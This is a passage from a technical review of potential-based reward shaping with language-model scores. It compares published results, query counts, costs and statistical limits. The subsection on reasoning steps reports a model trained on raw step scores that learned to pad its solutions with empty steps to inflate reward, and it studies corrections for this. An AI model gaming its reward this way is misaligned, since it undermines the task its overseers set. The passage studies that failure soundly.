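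Both statements could be true if the misled agents fell behind at first and overtook the baseline later. Many unshaped runs never reach the goal, which keeps their average return low, so an agent that starts in the wrong direction can still pass that average once it finds the goal. If so, labels begin to speed up learning from the start at roughly 0.6, and shaping has some benefit even below that. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the benefit comes from more efficient exploration. The level of the potential may contribute, because untrained or contradictory scores give every state a potential near 0.45, which acts like raising all the starting Q-values by 0.45. The agent then gets slightly less from familiar states than its Q-values predict, so it is more likely to try new ones.

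The threshold of 0.6 applies to random errors. The program reverses each label independently, and the score network receives almost 5,000 labels over a million steps, so it can average out many of the errors. A language model that is right 60 percent of the time may mislabel the same states every time. In the button task, 59.4 percent accuracy was enough for fast learning, but many of the errors came from order bias, which shuffling the images turns into random noise. The same accuracy might help little if the model consistently labeled a closed door as open.

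### Gains over training on outcomes alone

Zhao and colleagues used potentials to train language models as agents. Their baseline, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at each task (eight here), compares each attempt's outcome with the group's average, and gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Their own method uses milestone potentials to credit each action separately. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three seeds.

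| Model trained | Household, outcome only | Household, potentials | Science, outcome only | Science, potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The potentials helped in all six settings, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points and by 5.1 on average. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between seeds. The success rates of the untrained models all match multiples of 1/128, so each test probably covered about 128 episodes, and the smallest gain amounts to four episodes. With tests of that size, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and only the largest gain is more than twice that. The consistency of the gains is better evidence than any single gain, because six improvements out of six would occur by chance about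 1.6 percent of the time if the method made no difference.

The experiment cannot show what caused the gain, because the method differs from the baseline in three ways: it adds progress scores, gives credit to each action, and uses the extra discount factor ρ, which keeps the potentials from canceling. Zhao and colleagues tested neither exact shaping nor a raw bonus.

Shaping can have an effect here only if each action receives separate credit. All attempts in a group start in the same state, so exact shaping would lower each attempt's total by the same Φ(s₀). The baseline uses only how each total compares with the group's average, so its updates would not change.

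The extra discount probably did not lead Zhao and colleagues' agents to prefer failure, because they set the success reward to 10. In the earlier example, the attempt that stalls at a high potential had a higher return than the one that succeeds on its 30th step because success was worth only 1. With a success reward of 10, the successful attempt's return is about 1.9, against 0.69 for the failed one.

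Other work on language-model agents also departs from exact shaping. *Tev* (2026) rewards differences in progress but deliberately gives up policy invariance so that a failed attempt that made progress scores higher than one that achieved nothing. It keeps the weaker property that any successful attempt outscores any failed one. *ProAS* (2026) includes the raw-bonus test missing from Zhao and colleagues' paper, using the same household benchmark and a simulated shopping site, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three seeds. Adding progress to the reward at each step worked less well than using it to adjust the credit from the final outcome. Neither method uses differences of potentials, so the result is evidence against raw bonuses but does not show that differences would have done better.

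Zhang, Li and colleagues used the discounted difference in potential alongside a task reward, with five runs per method. Besides their code and preference versions, they tested a third, based on a library of goals that the language model had suggested for recorded behaviour. This version finds the three recordings most similar to what the agent has just done. The potential is the similarity between the agent's recent history and the closest of the goals stored with those recordings.

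In four tasks that required finding an object in grid worlds 20 to 30 squares wide, all three versions generally learned faster than four exploration methods, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. When the agent had to find two objects in order, it hardly ever succeeded with the exploration methods but still solved the task with the potentials. In Crafter, the preference and goal versions did best in most tasks. The benefit was especially clear for making a wooden pickaxe, which requires a particular sequence of actions.

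These results show that a language model's knowledge can help, but they reveal little about the effect of the reward's form, because no agent received the same scores as a raw bonus. The closest comparison is with *Motif*, which adds a learned preference score directly. The potentials performed well against it on a grid 30 squares wide, but *Motif* learned its scores from data for that single task, while the potentials came from a broader collection. The two methods therefore differed in their scores as well as in how they used them.

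### Scores for steps of reasoning

Further evidence on raw score bonuses comes from training language models to solve mathematics problems. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, and a checker rewards a correct final answer. The state is the solution so far, and each added line produces the next state.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such scores directly to the success reward while training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark. The resulting model was less accurate than one trained on the success reward alone. It had learned to pad its solutions with short steps that contributed nothing, some just a single word or an emoji. Most steps earned a positive score, so padding raised the return, which reached about 146 in one solution.

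They then tried two corrections. One limits each step's reward to at most zero, so extra steps cannot earn anything. The other, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so repeated steps with similar scores add almost nothing. Both stabilised the training of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Like the difference that Lin and colleagues use, Delta limits what an agent can gain by lingering, but it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

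Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two methods that do give this guarantee, both from research on potential-based shaping. The simpler one, generalised reward matching (GRM), subtracts a solution's average step score from each of its steps, so the adjusted scores add up to zero. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps and a correct one has three, every step scores 1, and a correct answer earns another 1. With raw scores, the wrong solution gets 10 and the correct one gets 4, whereas with GRM they get 0 and 1. The second method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), lowers the step rewards of wrong solutions and raises those of correct ones where necessary, so that correct solutions still score higher.

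They applied each method to about 84,000 recorded solutions to 5,750 questions, with every line labeled 1 or −1. For each question, they identified the solution with the highest total reward. The table gives the percentage of all solutions in each of four groups, based on whether the solution is correct and whether it has the highest total for its question.

| Step reward | Correct, highest total | Correct, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
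|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With raw scores, 86 percent of the correct solutions had a lower total than some other solution to the same question, and about 30 percent of the top solutions were wrong. Delta almost eliminated the first problem, but about a fifth of its top solutions were still wrong. A likely reason is that summing the differences leaves a leftover score at the end of the chain, as happens when the terminal potential is not zero.

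The perfect results for GRM and ADOPS follow from how the methods work. Forbes and colleagues trained no model, so their analysis shows which solutions each reward favours, not how well a model would learn from it. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports their concern with a training experiment on a related correction, which centres the step scores of wrong solutions so that these gain no overall advantage. Without the centring, the trained model's score fell from 74.9 to 67.8 on one set of mathematics problems and from 35.1 to 30.8 on another, and its solutions to harder problems tended to get longer.

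Rewarding differences can also do harm. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) trained language models on a reward derived from demonstrations, with and without a term for the change in estimated value from one token to the next. With γ = 1, these changes cancel over a whole answer, so the term should not affect which policy is best. But including it lowered the models' win rates against other models, typically by 2 to 7 percentage points, because the value estimates were noisy and the cancellation does not remove noise from individual steps.

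### An exact potential that did not reliably help

Obstacles can remain even when the estimates are exact. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) had an agent play a broker who chooses a trading speed 5,000 times per episode while dealing with a well-informed trader and a stream of random orders. The game has a known exact solution, so they calculated the value of every state under the best strategy and used it as the potential Φ, with γ = 1.

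In theory, this makes the task much easier. If v is the speed the agent chooses and v\* the best speed in that state, the expected shaped reward is

−c(v − v\*)²,

where c is a positive number that depends only on the time. Each choice receives an immediate penalty for its distance from the best one, and the agent no longer has to consider later consequences.

Wong and Campajola trained five pairs of agents with PPO for four million steps each. Both agents in a pair had the same starting weights and market data, but only one received the shaping term. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and the shaped agent did better in three of the five pairs. Unshaped agents' payoffs in this setting were about 6 or 7 below the best strategy's, so the average gain would have closed only about a quarter of the gap.

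The shaping term also increased the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75 percent. The original reward depends only on the current state and the chosen speed, while the shaped reward also depends on the value of the next state, which varies with the random orders. The expected penalty for a poor choice was correct, but the agent had to detect it among larger fluctuations in the reward.

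This result is consistent with the gains in the robot and grid tasks, because the broker's original reward already arrives at every step and leaves no long gap in feedback for a potential to fill. But the result shows that replacing a language model's rough scores with perfect ones would not guarantee faster learning.

### How far small samples and simple tasks limit the results

The broker study, unusually, reports a confidence interval for the effect of shaping, but five runs are too few to establish much. The interval's width implies that the gain varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 5.3. If the true average gain were 1.57, distinguishing it from zero would take roughly 45 pairs.

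Sparse rewards cause a different problem, because a run either finds the goal and learns quickly or never finds it. Suppose an unshaped agent has a 40 percent chance of finding the goal during training. With five runs, there is a 34 percent chance that at most one succeeds and a 32 percent chance that three or more do. The same baseline could therefore look hopeless in one experiment and fairly good in another. This particularly affects the curves of Müller and Kudenko, because many of their unshaped runs stayed at zero. The slight improvement in the drawer and door tasks could easily be due to chance. Their test of label accuracy is more reliable because it used 20 runs per setting.

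Small samples matter less when an agent's failure has a clear cause. The theory predicts that raw bonuses will lead to padded solutions and a success rate that falls while the reward rises, and these failures appeared with different algorithms and in unrelated tasks. Five seeds are enough to make such a failure credible, but too few to measure how often it will occur or to rank two methods whose curves nearly overlap, as they do in Lin and colleagues' control tasks.

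The tasks are also short. An expert can complete each of Müller and Kudenko's tasks within 50 steps, and Zhao and colleagues stop every attempt after 30 actions. A longer task would give an agent more time to collect a raw bonus by lingering, which should favour differences. But it would also contain more states that look alike to a language model, so the potential might be flat or wrong for long stretches. Lin and colleagues list simple environments as a limitation of their study, partly because GPT-4 ranked states there almost perfectly, leaving few errors that one form of reward could handle better than the other.

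## What each design costs in queries

The number of queries a design needs depends mainly on whether it queries the language model about steps, states or pairs of states. A training run usually has far more steps than abstract states, and there are far more pairs of states than states. Two designs that produce similar potentials can therefore differ a thousandfold in the number of queries.

### Counting formulas

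Let T be the number of environment steps, N the number of abstract states and k the number of times the program repeats each query. The table evaluates each formula at T = 1,000,000, N = 1,000 and k = 5, and assumes 5,000 labelled pairs for the score network.

| Design | Queries before repeats | One answer each | Five answers each | Accuracy and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh score on arrival | T | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Covers every state the agent reaches, with a new error on each visit |
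| Fresh scores on arrival and departure | 2T | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Same coverage, but the potentials no longer cancel |
| Stored score per abstract state | N | 1,000 | 5,000 | Covers every abstract state, as accurately as the model can give numbers |
| Comparison of all pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 499,500 | 2,497,500 | Compares each state with 999 others, which averages out many random errors |
| Sorting by comparisons | about N log₂ N | about 10,000 | about 50,000 | Gives an order but no distances, and wrong answers can misplace states |
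| Milestone ladder | N, plus 1 to build the ladder | 1,001 | 5,001 | Covers every abstract state, but with few distinct values |
| Score network | number of labels | 5,000 | 25,000 | Covers new states too, but adds the network's own errors |

Asking every comparison in both orders doubles the number of comparison queries. The stored designs may need fewer queries than the table shows, because the program can wait to ask about a state until the agent first reaches it.

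The formulas for stored scores do not include T, so a run of ten million steps needs no more queries than a run of one million if the agent meets the same 1,000 states. Storing scores saves almost no queries when descriptions hardly ever repeat, as with camera images or full histories, because N then grows almost as fast as T.

Sorting needs so few comparisons because it infers most of the order. If C is ahead of B and B is ahead of A, the program never has to compare C with A. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 states. But it treats every answer as correct. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, about 900 of those answers will be wrong, and the program can't detect the errors because it skips the comparisons that would contradict them.

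Sorting is also slow for the number of calls it makes, because each comparison in a merge depends on the one before. With 1,000 states, the last merge can take 999 comparisons in sequence. Even if merges at the same level run in parallel, the whole sort can take about 1,990 comparisons in sequence, or 33 minutes at one second per call. A program that scores the 1,000 states individually can send all its queries at once.

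A compromise is to compare each state with ten others chosen at random, which takes 1,000 × 10/2 = 5,000 comparisons, and then fit Bradley–Terry scores to the answers. The program can send these queries together too, and contradictory answers partly cancel. Comparing only neighbouring states takes fewer queries, about 2,000 if each state has four neighbours, but errors then build up along a route. If each fitted gap is off by 0.3 at random, the total gap between two states 25 steps apart will be off by about 0.3 × √25 = 1.5.

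The ladder takes about the same number of queries as a stored score, but it also needs a successful demonstration. Zhao and colleagues use 4 to 10 intermediate milestones plus a start and an end, so 1,000 states would share at most 12 values. But the model has to choose numbers only once, when it builds the ladder, rather than for each state.

A potential written as code needs the fewest queries of any design when the simulator has readable variables. Zhang, Li and colleagues typically needed 50 queries to write and revise theirs, and that number doesn't depend on T or N.

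### Query counts in published runs

Published runs range from a few thousand calls to several hundred thousand. The last column shows whether a second training run needs new labels.

| Work | What the model judges | Calls | New labels for each run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Pairs of five-step segments | 2,000 | No, and several tasks share them |
| Lin and colleagues, one query | Pairs of consecutive states | 1,000 to 6,000 | No |
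| Lin and colleagues, five queries | Pairs of consecutive states | 5,000 to 11,000 | No |
| Müller and Kudenko | Pairs of images | about 4,950 | Yes |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Pairs of game messages | about 500,000 | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Single game messages | about 810,000 | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Histories, placed on a ladder | up to 3,840 per update | Yes |

Müller and Kudenko collect 20 labels every 4,000 steps, which implies 5,000 labels over a million steps, or about 4,950 without the initial exploration. They set a maximum of 20,000 queries, but no run reached it. The earlier system they built on draws 40 pairs at a time and uses two calls per label, one to describe the images and one to extract the preference. On the same schedule, it would need about 19,800 calls. Drawing fewer pairs halves that number, and choosing a model that reliably puts its answer in the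 required format halves it again, because one call per label is then enough.

Ten labels per batch worked about as well as 20 in the tests, so about 2,500 calls might have been enough. Measuring the model's accuracy took 10,000 comparisons per task, twice as many as a training run used.

Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million observations. Between 5 and 10 percent of the pairs contained two identical messages, which the program recorded as ties without asking the model. About 10 percent of the model's answers contained no valid choice and needed a follow-up question. The skipped pairs and follow-up questions roughly cancel out, so labelling took about 500,000 calls. They had to label all the pairs again for each new prompt.

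The researchers may have needed far fewer pairs, since agents did almost as well with about 100,000. Performance collapsed when only a few tens of thousands remained. However, the researchers removed pairs according to the game score of the episodes they came from, not at random, so the smaller sets also had less variety or came from weaker players. A random sample of the same size might have worked better.

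The language model's speed, not the agent's need for labels, determined the count of 810,000 in Zheng and colleagues. The model ran continuously alongside the agent for 19 to 20 hours and labelled about 11.5 messages per second. At that speed, labelling all two billion of the agent's steps would have taken about five and a half years.

Zhao and colleagues' potentials depend on the whole history, so storing earlier results can save few queries. Each policy update uses 16 tasks, with eight attempts per task and at most 30 actions per attempt, which gives up to 16 × 8 × 30 = 3,840 histories to place. Training lasts 100 epochs, so a run needs up to 384,000 placements if each epoch contains one update. Building the ladders adds at most 16 calls per update, or 0.4 percent.

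Hounwanou and colleagues estimated that shaping would take two calls per step. Without stored scores, each of their 30,000-step runs would have needed 60,000 calls. Their 92 planning calls took 1.32 hours on a CPU, or about 52 seconds each. At that speed, one run would have taken 36 days. The real figure would be lower because a score is shorter than a plan, but 36 days fits their estimate of weeks. If their captions had distinguished 200 situations, scoring each one once and storing the results would have taken about three hours.

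The program had already limited queries for plans by storing the first plan for each task and requesting a new one only every 1,000 steps, which kept the total to about 30 calls per run.

### Tokens, time and money

Providers charge by the token, usually with a higher price for output than for input. The cost of a run is

calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

Suppose each query has 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. If a small model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and a large one costs $5 and $25, a query costs $0.00009 with the small model and $0.005 with the large one. The per-token prices are round figures for illustration, not any provider's actual prices, which change often.

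The two running-time columns use measured speeds. Zheng and colleagues report the speed of an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU, and Hounwanou and colleagues report the speed of a 14-billion-parameter model on a CPU.

| Design | Calls | Time on an A100 | Time on a CPU | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored score, five answers | 5,000 | 7 minutes | 3 days | $0.45 | $25 |
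| Sorting, five answers | 50,000 | 1.2 hours | 30 days | $4.50 | $250 |
| Two fresh scores per step, one answer | 2,000,000 | 2 days | 3.3 years | $180 | $10,000 |
| All pairs, five answers | 2,497,500 | 2.5 days | 4.1 years | $225 | $12,500 |
| Two fresh scores per step, five answers | 10,000,000 | 10 days | 16 years | $900 | $50,000 |

Having the model reason before it answers can cost more than repeating the query. If the model writes 1,000 tokens instead of 100, a call costs five times as much with the small model and five and a half times as much with the large one. A designer who wants five answers per state should check whether reasoning improves them enough to justify the price. Images also add input tokens, so comparing two pictures can cost much more than comparing two captions.

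Among these runs, only Zhang, Li and colleagues itemise their costs, using 2024 prices. Their 2,000 preference calls cost $1.50 with GPT-3.5-turbo and $90 with GPT-4. Their 50 calls for writing code cost $0.15 with GPT-3.5-turbo and $18 with GPT-4. Each GPT-4 coding call cost eight times as much as a preference call, so comparing designs by call count alone can be misleading when their prompts differ greatly in length.

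A design that makes few language-model calls can still be slow to train. On one large grid-world task, agents took 6.57 hours to train with the potential written as code and 6.67 hours with the preference network. The version based on a library of suggested goals used 500 calls, a quarter as many as the preference network, but took 25.42 hours because it compared text throughout training. Four exploration methods that used no language-model labels took between 11.51 and 17.87 hours.

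### More states or more repeats

With a limited query budget, the first answer for a state usually reduces error much more than the second. Suppose the true potentials are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every state without an answer gets the average of 0.5. The expected squared error for such a state is 1/12 ≈ 0.083. The answers for state B in the running example have a standard deviation of about 0.071, so one answer reduces the expected squared error to 0.071² ≈ 0.005, if the model has no consistent bias. A second answer reduces it to 0.0025.

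The first answer for a state therefore reduces squared error by 0.078, the second by 0.0025 and the fifth by 0.00025. Because the first reduction is about 31 times the second, querying a scored state again is a better use of a call than querying an unscored one only if the agent visits the scored state at least 31 times as often.

A first answer has less advantage over a second if the program fills in an unscored state by copying a neighbouring state's potential rather than using the average. If the neighbour's true potential differs by 0.1 and its score has the same noise, the squared error is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. A first answer then reduces the error by 0.010, still four times as much as a second answer for another state. The designer should normally score every state once before repeating any query, then use the remaining queries on frequently visited states whose neighbours have similar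 scores.

New pairs also help a score network more than repeats do, because the model may make the same mistake each time it compares a given pair. If repeated errors have a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula for panels of judges, five answers about the same pair are equivalent to only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. Five different pairs give the network five pieces of evidence, although their errors can also be correlated if the pairs are similar.

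### Repeating only where answers disagree

A designer can save many repeats by asking twice and stopping if the answers agree. Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time on every pair and its errors are independent. Two answers disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the program asks three more times in those cases, the average pair needs

2 + 3 × 0.18 = 2.54 calls.

The majority is then right for 98.5 percent of pairs, compared with 99.1 percent if every pair gets five answers. For 1,000 pairs, the designer saves 2,460 of 5,000 calls and gets about six fewer correct labels. If the model is right only 65 percent of the time, two answers disagree for 45.5 percent of pairs, and the average rises to about 3.4 calls per pair.

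The rule works less well when the disagreement comes from order bias, as in Müller and Kudenko's window task, because asking again would mostly produce the same contradiction. Recording a tie or changing the model then uses fewer queries.

### A small model asked often or a large one asked once

The choice between several votes from a small model and one call to a large model depends on how many votes the small model needs to match the large one's accuracy. In the grid world with one locked door, Lin and colleagues found that Mixtral ranked 65 percent of pairs correctly and Llama-3 70B ranked 89 percent. If Mixtral's errors were independent, a majority of 15 votes would be right 88.7 percent of the time. One call to Llama-3 is therefore cheaper than 15 votes from Mixtral unless it costs more than about 15 times as much as one Mixtral call. If Mixtral's errors were correlated, it would need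 more votes, and perhaps no number would be enough.

Llama-3 8B was right only 54 percent of the time on the same task. It would need more than 230 independent votes per pair to reach 89 percent, so it would be a poor choice even at a very low price.

On easier questions, a larger model may not help. GPT-4 cost Zhang, Li and colleagues 60 times as much as GPT-3.5-turbo for the same preference labels, but agents in their grid world learned about equally well with either. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a small model could match larger ones on comparisons but not on ladders, so comparisons may be a better use of a small budget.

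A designer can also combine the two models. Suppose the small model judges 1,000 pairs in both orders, and the large model judges only the 18 percent on which the small model's two answers conflict, also in both orders. At the example prices, the 2,000 small-model calls cost $0.18 and the 360 large-model calls cost $1.80, compared with $10 for using the large model on every pair. This method misses pairs on which the small model gives the same wrong answer in both orders, so the large model should also judge a random sample of the remaining pairs.

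A designer should run a short trial before making any of these choices. With 100 pairs whose correct order is known, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 5 percentage points, just enough to distinguish 60 percent from chance. The trial takes 100 calls per model, or 200 if each pair is presented in both orders, and can prevent the designer from collecting thousands of useless labels.

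### Labels before or during training

Labels collected before training can be reused in every later run. Researchers usually train at least five agents per setting, and often more while they adjust the learning algorithm. Müller and Kudenko collect labels during training, so five runs of one task take about 24,750 calls. A fixed set of 4,950 labels would have been enough for all five. Klissarov and colleagues used one set of 500,000 labels for five tasks with ten runs each, or 10,000 labels per run.

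But collecting varied states in advance can take more computing than labelling them. Klissarov and colleagues collected their data from ten agents, each trained for a billion steps. At their simulator's speed of about 20,000 steps per second, those ten billion steps take nearly six days of computing before the first label. Zhang, Li and colleagues needed only five million steps of exploration and could spread both the steps and the labels over several tasks.

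Labelling during training avoids this preparation and covers states that an early agent could not have found. The program has to choose which states to label, since the agent produces them faster than the model can answer. Zheng and colleagues queue unlabelled messages and send the newest to the model first, so that labelling keeps up as the agent reaches new parts of the game. They suggest choosing messages by uncertainty instead, but did not test this.

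A designer can combine the two approaches by saving the labels from the first run and starting later runs with them. Each later run needs new labels only for states that earlier runs did not reach. The saved labels remain useful only while the task, prompt and language model stay the same.

### When shaping is not worth its queries

Shaping is worthwhile if the environment steps it saves would cost more than the language model calls it uses. If a call costs q, a step costs e, and the run uses Q calls, shaping has to save more than Qq/e steps. Müller and Kudenko similarly describe their method as trading extra language model computation for fewer interactions with the environment.

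When the simulator is fast, each call takes as long as many steps. The system of Zheng and colleagues runs about 32,000 steps per second without labelling, while their language model labels 11.5 messages per second. One call therefore takes as long as about 2,800 steps, and 5,000 calls take as long as 14 million. A run of one million steps lasts 31 seconds, so a designer who expects the agent to learn within a few million steps would do better to run the simulator for longer than to query the model.

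The comparison changes if the agent would otherwise need billions of steps or might never reach the goal. It also changes if a second machine does the labelling while the agent trains, as in their system. At the speeds they report, two billion steps take 17.4 hours without labels, 18.5 hours with labels stored in a table and 21.4 hours with a network trained on the labels. The designer then pays for a second machine throughout the run but loses little time.

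On a physical robot, even a small saving in steps is worth the calls. At ten steps per second, a million steps take about 28 hours, while 5,000 calls on an A100 take about as long as 4,300 steps. If the robot costs $20 an hour to run, the million steps cost about $556. Even with the large model, which costs $25, shaping pays for itself if it saves 5 percent of the steps.

Shaping is also a poor use of queries when the designer already has a good potential or the model cannot judge the task. If an environment has only a handful of abstract states, as in the running example, a person can quickly write the values by hand. If the simulator reports the distance to the goal, a line of code gives a finer potential than any ladder. If accuracy in the trial is near 50 percent, as in Müller and Kudenko's drawer and door tasks, the designer should change the prompt, the camera or the model before collecting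 more labels.
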